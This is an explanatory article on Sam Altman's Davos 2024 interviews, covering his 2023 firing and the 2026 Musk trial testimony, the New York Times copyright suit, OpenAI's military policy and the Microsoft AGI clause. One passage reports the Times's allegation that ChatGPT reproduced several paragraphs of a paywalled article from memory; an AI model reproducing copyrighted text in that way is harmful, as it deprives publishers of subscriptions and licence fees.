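# Sam Altman at Davos in January 2024: what he said about his firing, the New York Times lawsuit and AGI

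## OpenAI in January 2024 and Altman's five appearances

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Between 16 and 18 January 2024 he spoke at five events in Davos, Switzerland, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of business and political leaders. OpenAI's board had fired him and then taken him back two months earlier, and the New York Times had sued the company three weeks earlier. Interviewers asked him about the firing, the lawsuit, and what would happen once AI could do most of what people do.

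Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Training large AI models cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company, usually described as "capped-profit", underneath the nonprofit. Its investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in (a hundred times for the earliest of them), and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive. The directors' duty was to the mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, rather than to the investors.

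Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. It had put in $13 billion, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), and reportedly owned 49% of the company, according to The Economist (2024). It also supplied OpenAI's computing power and held an exclusive licence to its technology, but had no seat on the board.

That board removed Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. On 27 December, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement over the use of its articles in ChatGPT.

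Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI about as capable as people across most work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it more strictly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's stated purpose is to build such systems safely. There has never been an agreed test for AGI, and Altman said at Davos that its definition had become "so fuzzy" that he hesitated to make forecasts with it. OpenAI did not claim that GPT-4, then its best model and less than a year old, met the definition.

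### The five appearances

The Forum's meeting drew 3,000 participants that year, including 1,600 business leaders and 350 heads of state and government ministers, according to Quartz. *Davos looks like an AI conference* (Oreskovic, 2024) noted that AI was one of the meeting's four official themes and that more than two dozen sessions dealt directly with it. Companies and news organisations also rent buildings in the town and hold their own events around the official meeting. Four of Altman's five appearances were at these unofficial events. It was his first visit, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s board was ‘sort of just neglected’* (Chan and Keaten, 2024) reported "rock star crowds".

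Altman first appeared on Tuesday 16 January at Bloomberg House, where the journalist Brad Stone interviewed him and Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs. The date comes from Bloomberg's report that day, *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). The interview covered the board, the lawsuit, elections, military work, energy and AGI. Bloomberg released the recording as a podcast, *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anna Makanju Talk AI Expansion, US Politics*, without a transcript, so most people know the interview through news stories and notes such as Ben's Bites' *Key statements from OpenAI at WEF Davos*. The newsletter's writer warned that most of the statements in those notes were slightly paraphrased, so the wording of the best-known one, the forecast that AGI would change the world less than people think, may not be exact.

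On Wednesday 17 January Altman spoke with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. The event was for the magazine's subscribers, who could send in questions. Its page, *A conversation with OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Microsoft’s Satya Nadella*, still described OpenAI as governed by the nonprofit and its charter. Competition regulators in the European Union and Britain were examining the companies' partnership, which gave both men a reason to present it well. The Economist found them upbeat and mostly "singing from the same hymn sheet". Its article quotes only fragments of the conversation, but the magazine also put the interview on its science podcast the following week.

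Altman spoke to Ina Fried of the news site Axios on the same Wednesday, at Axios House. Morrone (2024) led the 17 January issue of the site's newsletter, *Axios AI+*, with the interview. The fullest written account is Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways*, a set of quotations with linking text rather than a transcript. Altman told Fried that his top priority was launching OpenAI's next big model, probably to be called GPT-5. OpenAI released a model of that name in August 2025.

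The official session, "Technology in a Turbulent World", took place on Thursday 18 January. *Davos 2024 Day 4* (Markovitz, 2024), the Forum's daily summary, places it on the fourth day of the meeting, which opened on the 15th, though a photo caption on Chan and Keaten's story says "day three". Digital Watch's *Technology in a Turbulent World* (2024) lists the time as 11:00 to 11:45. Fareed Zakaria of CNN moderated. Altman appeared with three other chief executives, Marc Benioff of the business software company Salesforce, Julie Sweet of the consulting firm Accenture and Albert Bourla of the drug maker Pfizer, and with Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's finance minister.

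The World Economic Forum published a full transcript of this panel, produced with speech recognition, and warned that it may contain errors. In one passage, Zakaria appears to say that the New York Times is complaining that OpenAI used its articles "excessively and properly", but he almost certainly said "improperly". The transcript is still a better guide to Altman's wording than Whiting's article on the session for the Forum, *Davos 2024*, which shortens and smooths several of his sentences.

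Zakaria spent much of the 45 minutes on trust. Altman described ChatGPT as "sometimes right, sometimes creative and often totally wrong", useful for brainstorming or for writing code that a person then checks, but unfit for life-and-death decisions. He expected people to come to trust AI systems much as they trust each other, by asking for the reasoning behind a conclusion and judging whether the steps make sense. He was less reassuring about alignment, the work of making a model act on the values its makers intend. He said OpenAI had made "massive progress" between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but he did not think the existing techniques would work on much more powerful systems, and new ones would have to be invented. He proposed to manage the danger through what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing successive models so that society has time to adapt and write rules. The question about his firing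 came last, with 42 seconds left by Sweet's count.

Altman's fifth appearance was that afternoon, at a Salesforce event where Benioff called him up from the audience as a special guest. The transcript page is undated, but Benioff wished the room good afternoon and mentioned that the two of them "just did a little panel together", which places the talk on the same day as the panel. The audience included Salesforce executives, customers and people from charities. Salesforce's transcript has no speaker labels, but the questions and answers are easy to tell apart. Salesforce was a partner of OpenAI, and Benioff's questions were friendly. He invited Altman to share "all your key secrets". The talk is useful mainly because Altman spoke at more length there than elsewhere about what he hoped AI would do. Above all, he wanted systems that speed up scientific discovery, within five years or perhaps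 ten.

### Military use, elections, users' values and energy

OpenAI changed its rules on military work days before Altman reached Davos. Until 10 January, its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others and kept weapons as an example, but dropped "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the change. The Intercept noticed it and reported it on 12 January.

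Makanju defended the new wording in the Bloomberg interview. She said the old rule was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and many people thought it ruled out work that OpenAI supported. She had in mind security software for open-source code, as part of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a possible use of AI to prevent suicide among veterans. The bans on developing weapons, destroying property and harming people remained. Asked whether the US government had wanted OpenAI to restrict its work with foreign militaries, Makanju said no and added that democracies needed "to be in the lead on this technology" (Stars and Stripes, 2024). Altman told Axios the next day that the company wanted to support the US government and would have to start slowly on many things.

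Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, had told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone would leave OpenAI free to support military operations in general. Later events roughly matched her warning. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $200 million, and at the end of February 2026 it agreed to put its models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, gives the terms. They allow the department to use the models "for all lawful purposes", which covers much more than the two projects Makanju described.

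OpenAI names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The weapons clause is narrower than the red line because it bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that its models run only in the cloud, and that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device.

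There is also a dispute about how often the models may refuse. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published a contract document with a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that language in a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told Biddle hours later to disregard the confirmation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported that the Pentagon had opened a military version of ChatGPT for unclassified work to a workforce of about 3 million on 31 August 2026.

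More than 60 countries were due to vote in 2024, and on 15 January OpenAI (2024) published a plan to prevent abuse of its tools, label AI-made content and direct people to accurate voting information. "Elections are a huge deal," Altman told Bloomberg, and he thought it good "that we have a lot of anxiety". He told Axios he was "nervous" but did not want to be "fighting the last war" on misinformation, and he rejected the idea that a large election team would solve the problem. OpenAI had far fewer people on election security than Meta or TikTok. Altman also said America would be fine whatever happened in the election, which Quartz took to mean that he was unworried about AI's influence on voters. Read on its own, the remark is about the outcome of the vote, and Quartz's interpretation is hard to reconcile with what he told Axios.

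Convincing AI fakes were less common in the 2024 elections than many people had feared. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, collected nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the presidential election and linked only 6% of them to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024). The Alan Turing Institute in London found just 27 viral pieces of AI-made content across the British, French and EU elections that summer, though its year-long study also concluded that deceptive AI content had amplified conspiracy theories, according to UKTN's *AI content ‘amplified harmful narratives’ in ‘year of elections’, report claims* (2024). These counts do not measure how many voters changed their minds. PetaPixel attributed the low numbers to AI images still looking less real than photographs, which makes 2024 a poor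 guide to later elections.

Altman also discussed whose values ChatGPT should follow. He told Axios that future products would need "quite a lot of individual customization" and would give different answers to people with different values, which would "make a lot of people uncomfortable". When Fried asked about countries, he said OpenAI would not go along with a country that held that all gay people should be killed on sight, which was "well out of bounds". But he said there were probably other things he personally disagreed with that another culture might accept, and that a toolmaker had to accept some discomfort about how people used its tools. He thought differences between users mattered more than differences between countries.

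This leaves many cases between the extreme one and ordinary disagreement, and Altman did not say who would decide where to draw the line. At the Forum panel the next day, he said the question of "who gets to decide what those values are" was harder than the technical one, and that it was up to companies like his to find a way to get society's input. OpenAI's first public answer was the Model Spec, a May 2024 document on how its models should behave. It separates rules that no user can override from defaults that users and developers can change. In 2025 the company let ChatGPT users choose among personalities, which change its tone and manner more than its moral or political positions.

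In the Bloomberg interview, Altman said that future AI would consume vastly more power than people expected and that "there's no way to get there without a breakthrough". *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (Reuters, 2024) reports that he meant nuclear fusion, or cheaper solar power with storage, and that he also wished the world would embrace conventional nuclear fission. At the Salesforce event, he called intelligence and energy the two "key inputs to everything else" and imagined energy at a tenth of its price, cheap enough to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

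In 2021 Altman had personally invested $375 million in Helion Energy, an American fusion company that later signed a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity. (Quartz wrongly reported that Microsoft owned Helion.) Helion's shareholders would benefit if people believed AI needed fusion, though Altman's stake doesn't make his forecast wrong. In July 2025 Helion began building the plant in Washington State from which it intends to supply Microsoft, with a target date of 2028. In the meantime, OpenAI's large data centre in Abilene, Texas, which started work in 2025, relies on the grid and on gas turbines.

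## The firing: Altman's account and the later testimony

Four directors removed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. In the announcement OpenAI (2023) published that day, they said they had concluded after a review that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it hard for them to do their job. They gave no examples. The charge was serious because the directors depended on the chief executive for much of what they knew about the company.

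The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his post as chairman and quit. Late on Sunday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and it offered to match the pay of any employee who followed them. On Monday more than 700 employees, with Murati's name first, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the two men came back. Sutskever also signed, and wrote the same day that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

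D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat when Altman returned, as Fortune (2023) reported. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft got a non-voting seat.

### What Altman said at Davos

Altman gave his longest account of those days in the Bloomberg interview. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (Pringle, 2024) reports him saying that he had been "super confused, super caught off-guard", but had accepted that the board was entitled to fire him. He began thinking about what to do next, and considered going back only when some directors called him the next morning. "The board did have all of the power there," he said. That was true on the Friday, but by the Monday nearly all the staff were threatening to leave, and the directors could hardly stand by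 their decision without losing the company.

Altman said 97% or 98% of employees signed the letter. He took this as a sign of their commitment to the mission, because a mass resignation "would have torched everyone's equity", and for many of them that was most of their wealth. But Microsoft's offer made leaving less costly than he suggested, and employees with that much equity also had a financial reason to want the old management back.

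When Stone asked Makanju about the episode, Altman cut in to ask whether he really wanted to spend the time on "the soap opera rather than what AGI is going to do". Stone replied that people were interested, and Altman let Makanju answer. Business Insider reported the exchange in *Sam Altman wants people to move on from the 'soap opera'* (2024). Makanju said the firing came the day before the whole company was due to take a week off, and that many staff spent that week sleeping on the office floor.

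The next day, Minton Beddoes reminded Altman of his "surprises from the OpenAI board". He joked that he believed in learning lessons early, "when the stakes are relatively low", VentureBeat reported. He made a similar joke to Axios, saying that 2023 had taught him "something about board members". He also told Fried that he wasn't sure of Sutskever's exact status at the company. In November, Altman had written that OpenAI was discussing how Sutskever could continue his work there, according to Fortune (2023), and seven weeks later the question was apparently still unsettled. Sutskever left in May 2024.

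At the Forum panel, Zakaria asked Altman what lesson he had learned. Altman said not to leave "important but not urgent problems" hanging. He said OpenAI had known that its board had become too small and lacked the necessary experience, but 2023 was such a wild year that "we sort of just neglected it". He also blamed the pressure of the work. With every step towards very powerful AI, he said, "everybody's character gets like, plus 10 crazy points", and he expected more strange events as the world got closer to AGI. When the directors asked about his coming back, he first said no because he was "very pissed". He changed his mind because he didn't want to see the company's value destroyed, or to let down its staff and customers.

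None of this answers the accusation that led to the firing, which was that Altman had not been straight with the directors. A board of nine experienced people would have depended on him for information much as the board of four did. Altman's lesson about size and experience is a reasonable one about how the directors handled the five days in November. A more experienced board might have consulted its main investor, heard Altman's side and prepared an explanation that the staff could accept.

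### The WilmerHale review

The new board had already commissioned an inquiry by then. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw it and chose the law firm WilmerHale, according to an update OpenAI (2023) published on 8 December. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It finished in March 2024, and the board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

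OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings. According to that summary, the firm traced the firing to "a breakdown in trust" between the directors and Altman. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", and that its public statement of 17 November had accurately described its reasons. They also criticised the directors for moving too quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Taylor told reporters on a call that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

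WilmerHale's best-known finding is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which means only that the board didn't have to fire him. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) took it to mean that the board should not have fired him. But a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it doesn't have to, and WilmerHale had just said that OpenAI's board was within its rights to do so.

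The summary also rules out several causes for the decision: concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and business partners. That excludes some of the wilder theories of late 2023, including the idea that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors. It also undercuts Axios's explanation during Davos week that a dispute over growth and guardrails had driven the tension. But the list does not include what Altman told the board, the only subject of the original complaint. OpenAI did not explain what had destroyed the directors' trust, and without the full report outsiders could not tell whether WilmerHale had found that Altman misled the directors.

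### Toner's account and the trial

Toner supplied some of the missing detail two months later in a podcast interview, which *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) describes. She said Altman had for years made the board's job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". According to Toner, the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies, and had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. She also said that in October 2023, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. The directors were by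 then talking seriously about firing him, she said. Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, by her account, but all four directors eventually decided they could not believe what he told them.

Toner had lost her board seat and had an interest in defending her decision. Few former employees could support her publicly, because OpenAI had threatened in its exit agreements to take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about this and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares.

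Much better evidence came from the Musk trial in April and May 2026, where jurors heard several of the people involved describe the firing under oath. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business, with Microsoft's help. The firing was not one of his claims, but his lawyer, Steven Molo, brought it up to argue that jurors should not trust Altman.

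Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single cause" for the firing. She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight, and said the directors began to consider removing him when Sutskever came to her with his own worries. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) also reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) reports that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence.

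McCauley described "buckets of concerns" much like Toner's, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said in testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026). She had also heard of a "toxic culture" in which other people at the company copied Altman's dishonesty.

Murati's testimony is harder to dismiss as self-justification, since she had no vote in the firing and had wanted Altman to stay. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", undermined her in her job, and was at times deceptive with her and others. It also reports that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification at the time and feared that OpenAI was at "catastrophic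 risk of falling apart". We therefore can't infer much about whether she thought him honest from her name at the top of the staff letter.

The same goes for Sutskever. He told the court that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, which is a reason for wanting Altman back but does not contradict the memo's accusations. He also estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had a lot to lose by damaging the company.

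Toner's story about ChatGPT also found some support in testimony from Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board from 2020 to 2023 and left before the firing. Zilis testified that the directors "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication to them. She is not a neutral witness, since she is the mother of four of Musk's children and works for one of his companies. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview and did not foresee its success, which may be why nobody thought to tell the board.

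These witnesses did not reach their views independently. Sutskever's concerns helped start the board's discussions, and the directors then compared notes for weeks. Murati and Sutskever have both since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Press reports of the witnesses' testimony contain more general descriptions of dishonesty than specific false statements that an outsider could check. Molo offered one such statement when he questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Molo contended that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said no board should tolerate such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo would prove the facts.

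Altman testified on 12 May. According to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*, he said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and that he felt bad about what he called "misunderstandings". He called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and criticised how the directors had handled it. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, reported that when asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he did not. He accepted that people had called him a liar, but described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

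Altman denies that he intended to deceive the board. A chief executive can leave a board badly informed without meaning to, and the statement of 17 November did not accuse him of doing so on purpose. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever did accuse him of lying, and the public record on that accusation consists of their accounts and Murati's on one side and his on the other.

He also questioned whether a lack of candour was why the board had fired him. "I do have doubts that was the full reason," he said, adding that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). This matches what he had said at Davos about the timing, and it is his best argument, because the call came two days before the staff letter and people do not usually invite back a man they have just dismissed as untrustworthy.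 Still, they might if they thought the company would collapse without him, as both Murati and Sutskever feared. WilmerHale, working for the board that had taken Altman back, found that the directors had stated their reasons accurately. Candour may not have been quite the full reason, since Toner and McCauley also cited resistance to oversight, though that hardly helps his case.

The trial also complicated Altman's remark to Bloomberg about the board's power. He had made removing the original board a condition of his return, and Molo questioned him about vetting its replacement with Nadella's approval. Nadella denied demanding that OpenAI take Altman back. He said Microsoft had wanted clarity and a stable partner, and had planned to hire Altman and his staff in case it needed them (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

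On 18 May the nine jurors rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation. They found that he had sued after the three-year limit had passed, and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors, or whether the directors were right to dismiss him.

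### The new board and the new structure

At Davos, Altman told Bloomberg that OpenAI's priority was to put a full board in place, and that he expected a lot of progress "in the coming months". The company would look at its structure only once the board was in place. He said it would "never be a traditional company" but should be willing to consider alternatives.

In March 2024, along with the WilmerHale summary, OpenAI announced three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman also rejoined the board, bringing it to seven members. The board also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and new committees, including one on the mission. Later that year it added Paul Nakasone, a former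 director of the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who works on AI safety.

This dealt with the problem Altman had described, but it is harder to judge whether it dealt with the one the old board had seen. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the first new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. OpenAI has also said little about how the board checks its chief executive. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted that the new board had reportedly set up an audit committee to review possible conflicts of interest, including Altman's, but that OpenAI had disclosed no details. At the trial, Musk's lawyers brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a stake, including the chip maker Cerebras and Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put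 AI trust on trial*.

Altman also said at Davos that the board needed "some accountability", and that the lack of it was "a clear issue with what happened". When he later testified, Molo pointed out that the board chooses the chief executive and that Altman sits on it, and asked whether he would ever fire himself. "I have no current plans to do so," Altman replied. He was also a director when the board fired him in 2023.

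In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still governs the company. At the time of the trial, its stake was worth about $200 billion, a little under a quarter of the company's $852 billion value.

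As Altman promised, OpenAI is still not a traditional company, but it is much closer to one than it was in January 2024. Altman told the court that he did not believe he could have got "much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit" any other way. Schizer disagreed, arguing that the nonprofit had given up significant value in both Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Schizer could not value the company's technology, and asked what part of its mission the nonprofit was too poor to pursue.

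### Microsoft and the AGI clause

In the Economist conversation, Minton Beddoes had raised the most consequential of the board's powers. She said OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that its commercial terms with Microsoft would not apply to that technology. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had paid for a licence only to what the company made before AGI. The purpose was to keep the most powerful systems under the nonprofit's control instead of an investor's. After November, the risk for Microsoft was clear, because the handful of people who had fired the chief executive without warning could also have cut off Microsoft's access to new systems by declaring them AGI.

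She attributed this rule to OpenAI's charter. The charter defines AGI, but it predates Microsoft's first investment by a year. The rule about Microsoft came from the companies' agreement and from OpenAI's public description of its structure.

Altman played down the clause, describing it as "a moment to reconsider", when the board would need time to sit down, and said he hoped OpenAI would go on selling its products. The clause itself was stricter, as it automatically excluded AGI from the licence. Nadella seemed unworried and said that governments and civil society would have a say by the time AGI arrived.

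He may have had a more specific reason for calm. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under the companies' undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) sets out this version of the clause and those that followed. If the report is right, the board had much less freedom to declare AGI than Minton Beddoes supposed, and neither man corrected her.

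The companies have changed the clause twice since. Under the October 2025 agreement, a panel of independent experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft kept its exclusive rights until that happened. The current terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026, replace that test with fixed dates. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

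Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue, about 11% of Microsoft's total, in the quarter that ended in September 2026. OpenAI's directors can still announce that the company has built AGI, but Microsoft would keep its licence and revenue share if they did.

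## The New York Times lawsuit: what Altman said and what the case has shown

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, seeking billions of dollars in damages. It included Microsoft because the company had built the supercomputers that trained OpenAI's models and sold products based on those models. The Times was the first major American media organisation to sue the two companies over copyright in its written work, according to its own reporters (Grynbaum and Mac, 2023).

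The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) still makes the same main allegations. The Times alleges that OpenAI copied millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and that the models memorised some of them and will repeat long passages almost word for word. In one example, a user complained of being "paywalled out" of "Snow Fall", a prize-winning article about an avalanche, and ChatGPT supplied several paragraphs of it. The Times also alleges that chatbots that search the web, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat, quote or summarise current articles so fully that readers have little reason to visit its site. It says this costs it subscriptions, advertising and licence fees.

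OpenAI's defence is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In judging purpose, they look especially at whether the copying is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work.

OpenAI published its reply on 8 January 2024, a week before Davos. The company said that training on public web pages is fair use, that it let publishers opt out anyway, and that repetition of memorised text was a "rare bug". It accused the Times of manipulating prompts to produce its examples and of "not telling the full story" about their talks, which OpenAI thought had been going well until 19 December. It said that no single source, including the Times, contributed meaningfully to its models. Ian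 Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, answered that OpenAI had conceded using the paper's work to build ChatGPT, and that this was not fair use "by any measure".

### Altman's three answers

Altman made OpenAI's argument most boldly in the Bloomberg interview. He said that some people believed their training data was very valuable and that OpenAI needed all of it, but that they were mostly wrong. GigaLaw's *We Do Not Want to Train on The New York Times* quotes him as adding, "We do not want to train on the New York Times data."

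He qualified this the next day. He told Axios that OpenAI could respect an opt-out, "but NYT content has been copied and not attributed all over the web", and that the company could not avoid training on those copies. Fried asked whether he would oversee a model built only on licensed and public domain text. "I wish I had an easy yes or no answer," he said.

At the Thursday panel, Altman said OpenAI was "open to training" on the Times but that it was "not our priority", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He distinguished training a model from displaying material in ChatGPT's answers. If a user asked what had happened at Davos that day, he said, OpenAI would like to show material from the Times or another paper, with credit and a link, and pay for it. He said OpenAI had offered, or at least wanted to pay, the Times "a lot of money" for this kind of display, and that the two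 sides had been in "productive negotiations" when OpenAI read about the lawsuit in the paper.

The three answers are compatible if Altman meant that OpenAI could do without the Times in future. But the lawsuit is about models that OpenAI had already trained, and for those his first answer is misleading. OpenAI may not have wanted Times articles in particular, but its own list of the websites in WebText, the dataset it built for GPT-2, ranks nytimes.com fifth, with 333,160 entries. According to PPC Land (2026), the publishers also say that OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use.

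Altman was right that an opt-out has limits. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive of web pages supplied much of the text for OpenAI's early models, agreed to remove Times articles, but Press Gazette reported that some were still in the archive in November 2025. An opt-out also doesn't affect models already trained on the text.

Altman's account of the negotiations is harder to check. The Times says it approached OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2023 with copyright concerns and spent months seeking payment and technical safeguards. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes good-faith discussions that ended without warning. Both accounts could be sincere, since one side can think talks are going well after the other has given up. But a lawsuit can't have been entirely unexpected, because NPR had reported in August 2023 that the Times was considering one.

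### Paying publishers

Altman's proposal centred on displaying news content, but OpenAI had already paid news organisations for training material. Its July 2023 agreement with the Associated Press covered part of the agency's text archive, and its December 2023 agreement with the German publisher Axel Springer covered both training and summaries in ChatGPT. Altman defended both deals to Axios.

OpenAI has kept Altman's promise at Davos to do more deals with publishers. By OpenAI's count, more than 20 publications have since become partners, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast, News Corp, Vox Media and Axios. Around the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI was reportedly offering publishers between $1 million and $5 million a year, according to GZERO Media's *Is ChatGPT stealing from The New York Times?*. News Corp's 2024 deal was reportedly worth over $250 million across five years, an annual average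 at least ten times the top of that range.

In May 2025 the Times too licensed its articles, allowing Amazon to display them and train on them. The deal makes it harder to argue that nobody would pay for training data, though a buyer may pay to avoid a lawsuit or to get convenient access, even if the law would let it copy for free.

Paying to display articles would not have settled the main dispute. Altman was talking about current news, but more than 95% of the Times articles in the lawsuit were published before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two-thirds were published before 1981.

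### Does one source "move the needle"?

"Any one particular training source doesn't move the needle for us that much," Altman told Zakaria. A rough calculation supports him on quantity. In its original complaint, the Times counted 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from nytimes.com in C4, a cleaned English-language subset of Common Crawl. Only Wikipedia and a database of patents supplied more. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of C4, also lists the Times among the dataset's best-represented websites. *BloombergGPT* (2023) puts all of C4 at 138 billion tokens, so the Times supplied about 0.07% of it. Different ways of splitting text into tokens change the total somewhat, but not enough to make the share large.

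However, OpenAI gave some datasets more weight than others. It built WebText2, the successor to WebText, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had liked, treating this as a sign of quality. WebText2 held less than 4% of the tokens available for training GPT-3 but made up 22% of the training mix, so its pages were used more than five times as often as they would have been if each dataset had been weighted by size. In an open-source re-creation of WebText2, the Times accounts for 1.23% of the sources.

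WebText2 made up 22% of GPT-3's training mix. If the Times's share of the text in WebText2 was similar to its 1.23% share of the links, it supplied about 0.27% of the mix through that dataset. Common Crawl made up about 60% of the mix and would add another 0.04% if the Times's share was the same as in C4. The total is roughly 0.3%, more than four times the simple estimate, and most of it comes from WebText2, the smaller dataset. This figure is approximate because OpenAI filtered Common Crawl in its own way and the Times's share of links may differ from its share of words. It also leaves out the copies on other websites that Altman mentioned to Axios.

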